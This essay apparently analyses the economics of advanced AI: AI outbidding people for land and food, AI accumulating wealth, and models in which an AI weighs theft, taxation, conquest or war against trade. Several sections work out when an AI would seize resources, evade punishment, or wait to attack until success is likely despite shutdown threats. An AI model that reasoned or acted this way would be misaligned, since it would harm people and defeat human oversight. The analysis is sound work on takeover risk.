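Suppose growing one person's food for a year takes half a hectare of land, plus other inputs such as seed and machinery. An AI then starts leasing land for solar panels and rents rise forty-fold, while better technology makes the other inputs cheaper.

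| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for a hectare | $500 | $20,000 |
| Other inputs for a year's food | $1,000 | $100 |
| Price of a year's food | $1,250 | $10,100 |
| Income of someone who owns five hectares | $2,500 | $100,000 |
| Income of someone who owns bonds | $8,000 | $8,000 |

The landowner's income now buys almost ten years' food, up from two. The bondholder's income now buys less than one year's food, down from more than six, although nobody has taken anything from her. Anyone who owns slightly more than half a hectare of land can afford to eat however high rents go, because the rent on it rises as fast as the cost of the land needed to grow their food. Shares are a less certain protection. Those in a company that sells computing to the AI would probably rise, but those in a restaurant chain would fall if its customers could no longer afford to eat out.

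### Markets that clear while people starve

The economist Amartya Sen explained famine as a loss of the power to buy food. What a person can eat depends on what she can grow and on what she can get for her work and belongings. Suppose a barber charges the price of a kilo of rice for a haircut. If other people's incomes rise and they bid up the price of rice fourfold, he must give four times as many haircuts to eat the same amount, and he may starve even in a year with a normal harvest. Sen applied this approach to the great Bengal famine. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, mention the earlier famine of 1770 in the Limousin region of France. Turgot, the government's representative there, attributed much of it to a lack of purchasing power rather than a shortage of grain.

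Coles and Hammond asked whether this could happen in a perfectly competitive market. They dropped the usual assumption that everyone could survive without trading and modeled an economy of farmers who differ only in how much land they own.

Imagine a village of 100 people with 200 hectares. A tonne of grain takes one hectare and three months' work, and a person needs one tonne a year to live. Forty people own five hectares each and the other 60 own nothing. The village can grow 200 tonnes, twice what it needs. But this takes only 600 months of work, and 100 people can supply 1,200, so workers compete for jobs and push wages down. Wages stop falling at one tonne a year, because nobody can live and work on less. At that wage there is work for 50 people. The 40 owners and ten of the landless take those jobs and survive, and the other 50 starve.

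The landowners eat well, since each earns one tonne of grain by working and another 3.75 tonnes in rent. All the land is in use and all the grain is eaten, so the outcome is efficient in the sense of the first welfare theorem. Feeding one more person would mean taking grain from a survivor. Coles and Hammond prove that, under fairly mild conditions, much more general economies also have a competitive equilibrium, and that it is efficient whether or not everyone survives. The starving can't do better by trading only among themselves, because they own no land.

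Coles and Hammond also compared remedies. In the village, they would work like this:

| Policy | Each owner eats | Each surviving landless person eats | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 tonnes | 1 tonne | 50 |
| Food subsidy | 4.75 tonnes | 1 tonne | 50 |
| Tax half of all rent and share it equally | 3.5 tonnes | 1 tonne | 0 |
| Share the land equally | 2 tonnes | 2 tonnes | 0 |

The food subsidy fails because it doesn't produce any more grain. If the government pays half the price, the price farmers receive doubles and shoppers pay what they did before. The extra money goes to landowners and workers, and the tax that funds the subsidy takes it back. This result depends on grain always needing land and labour in the same proportions. Coles and Hammond don't expect private charity to be enough, because each donor would rather somebody else paid.

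Sen, Coles and Hammond wrote about human economies. Applying their work to AI is an inference, but a fairly direct one, because the AI only has to change the price of labour and land. If robots do all the farm work at almost no cost, wages fall to zero and the 60 landless people die. If an AI also leases land for solar panels, each owner can keep one hectare for food and lease out the other four. The village then grows 40 tonnes of grain instead of 200, and every market still clears.

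The rent tax would keep working in this village. With free robot labour, a tonne of grain costs as much as the rent on one hectare. Half the rent on 200 hectares, shared among 100 people, gives each of them the rent on one hectare, which buys a tonne of grain however much the AI bids. A basic income fixed in dollars would buy less grain as the AI bid up rents.

### Machines as a second population

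Economists ordinarily count a worker's food as consumption, which is the purpose of production, and a computer's electricity as a cost of production. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, treats the two alike. In his framework, people and AI systems both absorb resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves, and both supply work in return. He tried to measure this absorption for the United States in 2018, using consumption for people (68% of GDP) and investment for machines (18%). Companies made those investments to earn money for human owners, so the figures don't show that machines were taking resources for their own ends.

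Korinek presented the long-run theory in a 2018 talk, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*. In his model, output depends on the work of people and machines and on something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. For example, suppose output is the square root of the product of land and work, and there are 100 units of land. A person does one unit of work and a machine does four, and each needs one unit of output to keep going.

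| | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The most people the land can support | 133 | 67 | 200 |
| The most machines the land can support | 0 | 400 | 400 |

People gain from having some machines. In the second row, the machines receive only what they need to keep running, and people receive everything else. A person's work earns a quarter of what she needs to live, and the rent on the land provides the rest. Korinek says this can be described either as people owning everything, including the machines, or as the machines being free but owning nothing. In the third row, the machines own the land, and a person who relied on her work alone would earn an eighth of what she needs.

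The model assumes that human numbers grow until people can only just survive, as Thomas Malthus expected. Rich countries haven't behaved like this, and a smaller population could live well in the second row. The more important result is about what happens if machines keep getting more productive. Korinek finds that the human population then shrinks towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

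- AI systems have no property rights, so people keep everything beyond what the machines need to run.
- AI systems have no use for any of the scarce resources that people's goods require.
- AI systems need something that only human labour can provide.

The second condition looks unlikely, because machines need energy and somewhere to put the equipment that collects it. If machines can also do all the work, people depend on the first condition.

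### How an AI's share of wealth could grow

People who own everything at the start might not keep it. In another talk, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek listed legal ways for AI systems to gain resources, including higher productivity and greater patience.

Suppose an AI owns 1% of all wealth and its wealth grows by 10% a year, while people own the other 99% and their wealth grows by 4%. After t years, the ratio of the AI's wealth to people's wealth is

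(1/99) × (1.10/1.04)<sup>t</sup>.

The ratio reaches 1 after about 82 years, when the AI owns half of everything. It reaches 99 after ln(99 × 99) ÷ ln(1.10/1.04), or about 164 years, when the AI owns 99%.

People wouldn't necessarily be poor by then, because their wealth would have grown about 620-fold and they could buy far more of anything that machines can produce in unlimited quantities. But total wealth would have grown about 62,000-fold. If the price of land rose at the same rate, people's wealth would buy only a hundredth as much land as it did at the start. A family that had kept its farm would still have all of it, while one that had sold the farm and invested the money at 4% could buy back about 1% of it.

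No economy is likely to sustain these growth rates for 164 years on a fixed amount of land, but the result depends only on the difference between the two rates. If people can buy the same investments as the AI, both earn 10%, and their growth rates differ because people spend six percentage points of that return and the AI spends none. The table shows the effects of some policies, not counting what people would gain from receiving the tax revenue.

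| Policy | AI's growth | People's growth | AI owns half after | AI owns 99% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% | 82 years | 164 years |
| Tax 30% of the AI's returns | 7% | 4% | 162 years | 323 years |
| People save more | 10% | 8% | 250 years | 501 years |
| Tax 60% of the AI's returns | 4% | 4% | Never | Never |

A small tax or a bit more saving only delays the result. People can prevent it only if their wealth grows at least as fast as the AI's, or if the law limits what an AI can own. A limit on each AI's wealth would not be enough if the AI could copy itself and give each copy a separate account.

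Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe two stages for tax policy as AI advances. In the first, AI displaces human labour, and governments may come to rely on taxing consumption instead of wages. In the second, AI systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources, so taxing human consumption may raise too little. They describe taxing the AI systems then as a harvesting problem, where the best tax rate depends on how much people discount the future.

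For example, suppose an AI's capital is worth 100 and grows by 10% a year. If people tax away 10 every year, the capital stays at 100 and they can collect 10 indefinitely. If they take only half the growth, they get 5 in the first year, but the capital grows by 5% a year, and after 15 years they are collecting more than 10 a year. Patient people would choose the lower tax, but a larger AI might have more influence over whether people can go on taxing it.

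In a later article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood say that taxing the resources these systems accumulate may become desirable in the longer term. They also say that AI taxes should distinguish services to final users from productive investment, which fits the earlier distinction between intermediate and final buyers. Unlike a tax on all computing, a tax on what an AI accumulates for itself would not fall on a hospital that uses AI to treat patients.

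The public could also own part of the AI companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for taxes that give the public equity in companies that make generative AI. If a company had to issue new shares worth 1% of its total to a public fund each year, the fund would own about 40% of it after 50 years. People's wealth would then grow along with the AI's, which wouldn't happen if they received an annual cash payment and spent it. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes denying machines legal personhood. Standardised digital records would track what each system does, and the companies that benefit would owe the tax. People would remain the legal owners, but they might not control what the AI does with their property.

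These policies protect different people. A ban on AI ownership helps those who already own something, but not the village's landless. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, says that owners of capital would become very wealthy and that others might depend on charity or redistribution. It also warns that if every new person or AI receives a share of a common pool of resources, the population will probably grow until they run short. An AI that can copy itself in minutes would make this a practical problem, so a basic income would have to exclude AI systems or limit how many could claim it.

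Even a person who starts with enough land may sell it or lose it to a creditor. Korinek's list of policies includes a "human reservation", which would set aside restricted property rights for people. One version might be land that its owners can lease to an AI but never sell. The owners would give up the chance to sell at a high price in return for rent that their grandchildren would also receive.

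### Whether the law would protect human owners

All of this assumes that the AI respects human property. Robin Hanson, whose model of space colonists appeared earlier, thinks this matters much more than what the AI wants. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares choosing future robots to choosing a new country. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where her skills were valuable and theft was rare, rather than one where people were weak and stupid or gave the right answers in a survey of values. A retiree would care less about the value of her skills but would still need people to respect her property.

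Hanson thinks that once robots are vastly more capable than humans, humanity will be in the position of a retiree. If the robots apply to people the same law they use to keep the peace among themselves, people's "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

The argument depends mostly on that "if". One reason to accept it is that breaking the law could cost the AIs more than they gained. Suppose people own 1% of all wealth, so that seizing it would make the AIs about 1% richer. If the seizure made the AIs doubt that their own property was safe, and they then spent 2% of their wealth on guarding it from one another, they would end up poorer. This protection is strongest when people own little. If people owned half of everything, seizing it would double the AIs' wealth, and the cost of extra security wouldn't deter them.

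However, AIs could keep the law for themselves and exclude people from it. A rule that protects only AIs' property is easy to understand, and no AI would risk losing its protection by becoming human. Human legal systems have excluded groups in this way. Coles and Hammond quote Cecil Woodham-Smith, a historian of the Irish famine, who traced Ireland's misery to a system of landownership produced by centuries of conquest, confiscation and punitive legislation. The new owners of confiscated land could still rely on the law among themselves.

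The line might be less secure among AIs than this suggests. If newer AIs are always more capable, an older one might fear that they will exclude it next, for the same reason it excluded people. It would then have an interest in a law that protects the weak. But this works only if the older AIs expect to fall behind and still have enough power to defend the law.

It also requires more than one AI. A reader of Hanson's post asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that the law must include effective ways to prevent centralised power. A single dominant AI would have no equals, so it wouldn't need a law to keep the peace with them. An early response to Hanson, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?*, makes a similar distinction. It argues that if one AI will soon control everything, its values are what matter. If AI improves in steps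 and no single system outgrows human society for a long time, rules are more useful, because outsiders can check whether an AI has followed a rule much more easily than whether it has good values. As an analogy, the essay says it is hard enough to check whether a company gives its employees toilet breaks, but virtually impossible to check whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values.

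Recent advocates of legal rights for AIs point out that newcomers who trade and innovate can make existing owners richer even when land is scarce. Mohseni (2026) reports in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to own property and make contracts would let AIs and people trade repeatedly to their mutual benefit. But they exclude the most capable AIs from this argument, because such AIs "may simply not need anything from humans". Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

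Mohseni counts Hanson's argument among the hopes that fail when AI becomes far more capable, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the bargaining broke down. Suppose people own half of all land and energy, and a conflict would leave them with a tenth. The AIs could propose a new law that leaves people with a fifth. People would be better off accepting it than fighting, so the property could change hands peacefully and legally. The AIs would need only a use for the land to propose this, even if they had no wish to harm people. Hanson mentions a version of this danger when he says immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which its existing citizens prosper.

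## Whether the AI would pay for resources or take them

The price of steel limits how much an AI uses only if the AI has to pay it. An AI that can take the steel will compare the price with what it would lose by taking it, including losses from any fighting or punishment and any steel that the mill would have made later but now won't. If it would lose less by taking the steel, a higher price gives it a stronger reason to steal rather than a reason to use less.

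### The jungle economy

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy in which agents take goods by force instead of buying them. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one holds. The economy is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything held by someone weaker.

Suppose there are 100 tonnes of steel, and an AI is stronger than a soldier, who is stronger than a clerk. The AI can use at most 60 tonnes and each person at most 30. The AI takes 60, the soldier takes 30 and the clerk gets the last 10. This outcome is efficient in the sense of the first welfare theorem, because giving the clerk another tonne would mean taking it from someone who wants it. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under standard assumptions, a jungle economy, which is run by force, has an equilibrium and that it is efficient, so such an economy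 can be as efficient as a market.

The clerk gets some steel only because the other two can't use it all. Without limits on what agents can use, the strongest gets everything, which Piccione and Rubinstein consider an uninteresting case. They defend the limits by pointing out that a person can physically consume only so much, which isn't true of a linear maximiser.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans puts an AI into this jungle. If the AI is stronger than every human and would still gain from more resources even when it held them all, then in the only equilibrium it has everything. If it stops gaining before that point, people keep the rest. Gans notes that paperclips currently require certain metals, so an AI using today's technology would have no use for many other resources. It would therefore spend some of its resources on research into making paperclips from other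 materials. It would stop when spending one more unit of resources on research made only one more unit usable, or when it could use everything.

The jungle model leaves out much of what makes theft difficult. *No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) lists some of the simplifications. Using force takes no resources, because a strong agent only has to turn up at the door and the weaker one moves out. The stronger agent always wins, and weaker agents can't join forces. This last assumption matters a great deal here, because it lets an AI slightly stronger than the strongest person take everything from eight billion people by meeting them one at a time. A real AI would also have to deal with police forces and armies.

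Gans drops one simplification by having the AI start with no power and spend resources to gain it. For example, suppose people hold 100 units of resources, divided equally among them, and the AI must spend 40s² units to overpower the weakest share s of people. Each person holds more than the AI would spend to overpower them, so it overpowers everyone, spends 40 units and keeps 60. If overpowering that share requires 100s² units instead, the AI stops after taking 50 units from the weaker half of the population and spending 25. The next 1% of people hold one unit, but overpowering them would require 1.01. The stronger half therefore keeps its resources, but the weaker half still loses everything.

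### Whether the AI would fear its own successor

Gans thinks that a paperclip AI might choose to stay weak. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, because specialists learn faster. He also assumes that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. To gain power, the paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on another AI that wanted power and would soon be the stronger of the two.

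People have trouble controlling a paperclip AI because it is stronger than they are, has a different goal, and wants the resources they hold. The paperclip AI would have the same trouble with a power-seeking AI, which would take its steel and use it to gain more power, so no paperclips would get made. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the power-seeking AI switched off. It could still build research AIs, because they would have no means of taking anything from it and would have the same reason not to build a power-seeking AI.

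The paperclip AI would then have to trade for its steel, and Gans concludes that its existence couldn't make people worse off. That conclusion doesn't follow, since an AI that pays for everything can still bid up the price of food. But his argument would at least rule out conquest if the AI were no better at controlling its creations than people are.

One reason for doubt is that the AI may find it easier than people do to pass on its goals. People struggle to write down what they value, while a paperclip AI could try to copy its own goal into its successor. This would be simple if the goal were in a separate piece of software. If it were spread across a large neural network, the AI might have to copy the whole network, and training the copy to seize things might change its goal. Gans also considers a successor whose goal is to collect resources for the paperclip AI. He argues that the successor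 could never be sure it had collected enough, so it would keep gaining power and resist being turned off. This resembles Bostrom's argument about miscounted paperclips.

The AI also doesn't need to be sure of keeping control before it builds a successor. In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, a plain-language version of the argument on Digitopoly, Gans says it would have to be 100% certain. But suppose the AI can make a billion paperclips by trade, or build a successor and make 100 trillion if it keeps control and none if it doesn't. A linear maximiser would build the successor if its chance of keeping control were better than one in 100,000. An AI with the logarithmic score described earlier would need a chance above 64%, because trade would score 9, keeping control 14, and losing control 0 if that left it with just one paperclip. The risk of losing control is therefore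 least likely to deter the kind of AI that has the most reason to take everything.

Gans admits that his result fails if an AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goal, and he leaves open whether it can. People often gain power without creating anything that has goals of its own. An army becomes stronger when it buys better rifles, and an AI might become stronger by studying computer security or designing drones. Research is also hard to separate from power, because a better explosive that a research AI invents for mining can be used as a weapon. A paperclip AI's caution would not help if a government deliberately built a power-seeking AI.

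### Punishment and escape

Thompson considers a harder case than Gans does, in which the AI is strong enough to control any AI it creates. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson works through four situations, each giving people less protection than the one before.

At first, people can still punish the AI. It decides whether to buy zinc or steal it, and then they decide whether to respond. They might fine it, limit its electricity or computing, or keep a deposit that it paid as a guarantee of good behaviour. Suppose people would lose 8 units of value from a theft, and recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would use up 5. The AI expects them to punish a theft, so it buys the zinc. If responding would use up 12, they will put up with the loss, and the AI will steal. Even a harsh punishment deters the AI only if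 people would be willing to carry it out.

Thompson accepts that people may tolerate some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. But an AI that could get away with stealing 4 might do it a thousand times. People who expected this would have a reason to punish the first theft even at a loss. The model doesn't cover this because the AI makes only one choice.

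In the second situation, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas and people can move some of their production there. If the local AI takes everything, they leave and it gets much less from then on. If it is patient enough, it "skims", taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", where AIs compete by stealing less. People are never paid, because for an AI this strong, skimming is always better than buying.

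The option to leave protects people only if they have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that a neighbouring AI would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent, but the AIs might instead agree to take the same amount. People must also be able to move what the AI needs. A programmer can rent servers elsewhere, but a zinc mine can't be moved, and an AI with its own mining machines may not need the miners to stay.

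### Why a lone AI might tax people

In the third situation, a single AI rules everyone, and people can neither punish it nor leave. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory governments. A ruler who controls everything has an "encompassing interest" in what people produce, because the more they produce, the more there is to take. If the AI takes all their zinc this year, people will have less reason to mine any next year. It might do better to tax them, which in this model is still theft but leaves people enough to keep them working.

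Let S be what the AI gets from its first theft, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it could collect every year as tax. The discount factor δ is the value that the AI puts today on one unit of zinc a year from now. Taxing people forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10, the threshold is 70/90, or about 0.78. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxation at 300 and theft at 190, so it taxes. An AI with a discount factor of 0.7 values taxation at 100 and theft at about 123, so it steals. Stealing gives the AI an extra 70 now but 20 less in every later year. This is like borrowing 70 at an interest rate of about 29% and never repaying the principal.

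Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Most of its existence is in the future, so it should care about the future more than a person does. He therefore warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by building them to care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power. Such an AI might steal everything at once if it became powerful anyway.

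But an AI that could live forever might still be impatient. If it expects a 30% chance each year that a rival will destroy it, it can't value next year's zinc at more than 0.7 times this year's, so it steals. Even an AI that cared only about the distant future might steal if it could invest what it seized. At a return of 40% a year, the extra 70 would bring in 28 a year, more than the 20 it gave up.

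The restraint also depends on how much the AI could produce without people. If it replaced the miners with machines, it would get more each year after the theft.

| What the AI gets each year after stealing | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 40 | None (the formula gives 1.17) |

The discount factor is always below 1 in this model, so no degree of patience is enough to prevent theft in the last row. The machines bring in 40 a year while people would have paid 30, so stealing leaves the AI better off both now and later. Thompson's model excludes this case by assuming that the tax is always larger than what the AI could collect after a theft. The model therefore depends on the AI having no better substitute for what people produce.

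Thompson justifies this with comparative advantage, since a superintelligence might have better things to do than mine zinc. As in the earlier example, where the AI outbids a person, that argument doesn't protect people if the AI could produce more with their land and energy than they do.

Even if the AI taxes people, they may not live well. Thompson says the same reasoning applies if the AI enslaves them. It would provide food, healthcare and education when the added output covered their cost, and it would avoid pointless cruelty. This would protect a healthy miner but give the AI no reason to feed people too old or ill to work.

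The AI might limit how much it takes to encourage people to produce more. Suppose people mine 60 tonnes when they expect the AI to take half, so it gets 30. If it could convince them that it would never take more than 40%, they might mine 100 tonnes, and it would get 40. Thompson notes that human rulers have accepted limits for this reason. People might be less likely to believe such a promise from an AI that nobody could punish.

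### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. This could happen if many AIs had weak control over the same people. If people mined a lot of zinc, the AI would steal it all, so they mine only what they need for themselves. They don't have to organise a strike, because anyone who mined more would lose it. The AI can't steal zinc that people haven't produced, so if it wants more than the little they have, it must pay first and wait for delivery.

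Suppose zinc bought this way is worth E to the AI when it arrives, and the AI could get I by leaving people alone and doing something else. It pays in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least I/E. If E = 50 and I = 40, the discount factor has to be at least 0.8, but if I = 10, 0.2 is enough. A less patient AI ignores people, who remain poor but keep what they have. If the AI pays, people get their best outcome in the model, which they never get from an AI that taxes them. Thompson adapted the idea from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

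The threat to produce less protects only what people have yet to make. Ore is in the ground whether or not anyone mines it, and people who grow just enough to eat still occupy fields that an AI could cover with solar panels. Thompson assumes that people living at subsistence have nothing worth the effort of stealing, which is unlikely if the AI wants land. The model also leaves out the possibility that the AI could force people to work by threatening to hurt them.

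Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would have more reason to pay if the harm were worse. But this would not work if they had nothing the AI wanted.

He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. With machines that bring in 40 a year, the first two are enough.

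### The cost of a fight

In Thompson's last three situations, using force costs nothing. In reality, force requires weapons, destroys property and may fail, so buying something is usually cheaper than taking it. Some countries have no army, yet their more powerful neighbours trade with them instead of invading. An AI might have similar reasons to avoid a war, especially if it depended on a few chip factories that its enemies could damage.

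But a single seizure can replace many years of purchases. Suppose an AI pays 20 a year for steel and discounts the future at 5% a year. Buying steel forever then costs it the equivalent of 400 today, so a war that costs 300 would be cheaper, even though it costs 15 times as much as a year's steel.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that an AI might try to seize resources even if it had very little chance of success. In its example, a person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used to make one.

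Suppose the person can make 100 videos a day and the world will last only one day. Trade saves the AI 1,000 joules, while seizing the person's energy would give it a million. According to the essay, the AI would attempt the seizure even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. The essay's energy figures imply a break-even chance of about one in 1,000, which is still very low.

This calculation assumes that if the attempt fails, the AI loses only the day's trade. The result is very different if the AI has energy of its own and people would respond to a failed attempt by shutting it down.

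| AI's own energy for the day | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1 million joules | 50% |
| 9 million joules | 90% |

If the AI has something to lose, the threat of a shutdown deters it far more than the loss of trade does. But the threat may only delay an attack, because if the AI is becoming stronger, it can trade peacefully until an attack has a 90% chance of success.

The essay also gives reasons why powerful countries don't invade weaker ones more often. Countries rarely have such a large advantage in everything. Most of another country's value is in its population and infrastructure, and an invader would need time to win over the population and rebuild the infrastructure. Governments are also averse to risk, rarely plan far ahead, and have to persuade their own people to support a war. These reasons would hardly apply to an AI that planned for the long term, wanted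 mainly land and energy, and had no public to persuade.

### Conquest and colonial trade

People who expect a superintelligence to take over often point to the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small expedition, and Francisco Pizarro took control of the Inca Empire with a few hundred men. But many local people who resented Aztec rule helped Cortés, and Pizarro arrived during a civil war, after disease had weakened the population. These cases show that a small group can exploit divisions in a much larger society. They are weaker evidence that superior intelligence or technology would be enough without those divisions.

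Settlers in North America could buy land or fight for it. According to The American Conservative, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in a 1994 article that this choice depended on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* reports that they found treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, after which disputes more often led to war.

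Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* dates the change to about 1840 and links it to the standing army created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, so they had more reason to look for a peaceful solution. An AI might also be quicker to start a fight if somebody else would bear the burden.

*Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) describes how the balance of power changed. By 1790, the federal government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. It had little money and no standing army, and it feared that Indigenous nations would ally with European powers. Indigenous nations arguably also had stronger forces, because bows were more accurate than guns and quicker to reload. In 1792, Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war to protect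 a few intruders' settlements would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

The settler population then grew from under three million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and railways carried settlers inland. Carlos and colleagues found that Indigenous nations tended to lose land sooner where neighbouring counties had more settlers. They also cite an analysis of treaty language showing that the terms became harsher over the century. Some areas went through up to five land transfers, often because the United States had broken earlier agreements. In 1871, Congress stopped making treaties with Indigenous nations.

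Legal rights gave the Cherokee little protection once the US government no longer had a strong reason to respect those rights. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Three years later, a group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the nation's land there, although the treaty was invalid under both Cherokee and US law. The army then forced the Cherokee who remained in Georgia to march to Oklahoma.

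People disagree about how much of this history counts as trade. Europeans and Indigenous people traded large quantities of furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts once accepted wampum (shell beads) as legal currency. But Carlos and colleagues see no sharp line between voluntary and forced treaties, because every negotiation took place under the threat of violence. Comparing the number of treaties with the number of battles therefore probably makes the early period look more peaceful than it was. Carlos and colleagues also note that the growing number of settlers may have raised the price Indigenous nations could get for their land, even as their bargaining power declined.

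Indigenous communities in Michigan were better able to resist removal. Only 651 of about 8,000 people moved west, probably because the soil and climate made settlers less eager for the land. A linear maximiser would be less likely to leave such places alone, because it could use poor farmland for solar panels.

The British East India Company did something closer to what Thompson predicts. It began as a trading company, acquired an army and the right to collect taxes, and came to rule much of India. Its revenue depended on what Indians produced, whereas settlers in North America could farm the land themselves and had little need for the people already there. Yet even rulers who depended on Indians' production did not reliably keep them alive. The Indian famine that Noah Smith mentions happened after the British government had replaced the Company and while that government was still collecting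 taxes there.

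## Whether the AI depends on people

The East India Company couldn't grow crops or weave cloth itself, so it depended on the people it ruled. AI systems now depend on people at least as much. Technicians repair their data centres, engineers keep the power stations running, and chip factories buy machines, chemicals and spare parts from suppliers in many countries. An AI that could take steel by force would still need people to do this work.

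This dependence gives people leverage, meaning what they can withhold from an AI or the losses they can impose on it. Their leverage shrinks as the AI becomes more independent, that is, as it could keep more of its full productivity without human labour and institutions.

Whether an AI can do without people depends on how long they refuse to supply it. If the power stations shut down, an AI without its own electricity stops almost at once. Stopping chip deliveries works much more slowly. Suppose a fifth of the AI's working chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. The AI still has 80% of its chips after one year and 51% after three, and it could use those three years to build a chip factory. The stoppage would also hurt people if their hospitals and food suppliers relied on the AI.

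### Leaving the world economy

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that people who imagine the future expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and small tribes did the same until a few centuries ago, so people tend to picture future factories and space colonies as similarly self-sufficient. But modern economies became rich through specialisation. A product may contain parts from several countries, made from materials mined in several others. Transporting all of this looks extravagant, but the gains from specialisation far exceed the cost.

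An AI that left the world economy would have to replace the specialists who work in it. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and the industry keeps up because a richer world can spend more on the problem. One small group could outgrow everyone else only if progress in its technology depended solely on its own discoveries, and Hanson knew of no technology like that.

He accepted that self-sufficiency is physically possible, but doubted that anyone would think it worth the cost. An AI that could make its own chips only at ten times the market price would keep buying them, and chipmakers acting together could charge it almost ten times as much before it started making its own. But it might accept the higher cost if independence let it take the land people live on.

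Hanson also pointed out that a self-copying factory would have to automate quality control, waste management and error recovery, which required far more advanced AI than anyone had in 1999. That was a good reason for doubt then, but a superintelligence could presumably do all of this.

In November 2008, Hanson republished parts of the essay during an online debate with Yudkowsky. *Total Nano Domination* (Yudkowsky, 2008) had just explained how a group might break away from the rest of the economy. A company that writes better software still has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility, and it can't improve either. A group that made more of its own inputs could use each improvement to speed up the next. Yudkowsky compared two machines sent back to 1950. A modern computer probably wouldn't let its owner take over the world, because computing power depends on chip factories that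 didn't exist yet. A nanofactory, which builds things from atoms and can copy itself, might if it came with a library of designs.

Yudkowsky agreed that real nanotechnology laboratories depended on the outside world for equipment, electricity and food. He also noted that a machine can be partly self-replicating, in that it might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from somebody else.

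Suppose a robot factory contains $100 million of parts. If it can make 90% of the parts for a new factory, measured by value, the AI has to buy the other $10 million from people. If it can make 99%, the same $10 million is enough for ten new factories. As the AI learns to make more parts, it spends less on human products per factory, but people can still stop its expansion until it can make all of them. Low spending is therefore weak evidence that the AI no longer needs people.

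Hanson replied that cheaper machines need not make production more local. The Seasteading Institute quotes him as writing that "there is no general law of increasingly local production", and that computing was becoming less local. This is a good argument against the idea that a small group could secretly outgrow the world, but the specialists in a large economy don't have to be human. AI systems could depend heavily on each other, just as the automated companies described earlier buy from each other. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment under his post, suggesting that many AI projects might trade among themselves, reach a compromise and "eat the biosphere" together. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, a later repost from the debate, wrote that interdependence doesn't help people who aren't part of it.

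An AI could also keep the benefits of the world economy by taking control of it. Like the AI in Thompson's model that taxes people, it would then need their work but not their consent.

Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. The robots would have to build and repair other robots as well as chip factories and power stations. If new tasks that only people can do keep appearing, the dependence might never end. Mohseni works out what would happen to people if AI became more independent of them, but he doesn't predict when or whether either development will happen.

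### Two ways to be better off

People often hope that they and AI will need each other, so both will gain from cooperation. Mohseni thinks this hope confuses two comparisons: people's lives with AI versus their lives before it, and accepting a bargain versus what would happen if bargaining failed.

Suppose people's welfare was 100 before AI and would fall to 40 without an agreement, because the AI would outbid them for land and energy. They would be right to accept an agreement that left them at 70, even though they would still be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

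Mohseni's model has one unit of resources, which people and the AI divide. If people get a share x, their welfare is

1 − e<sup>−sx</sup>,

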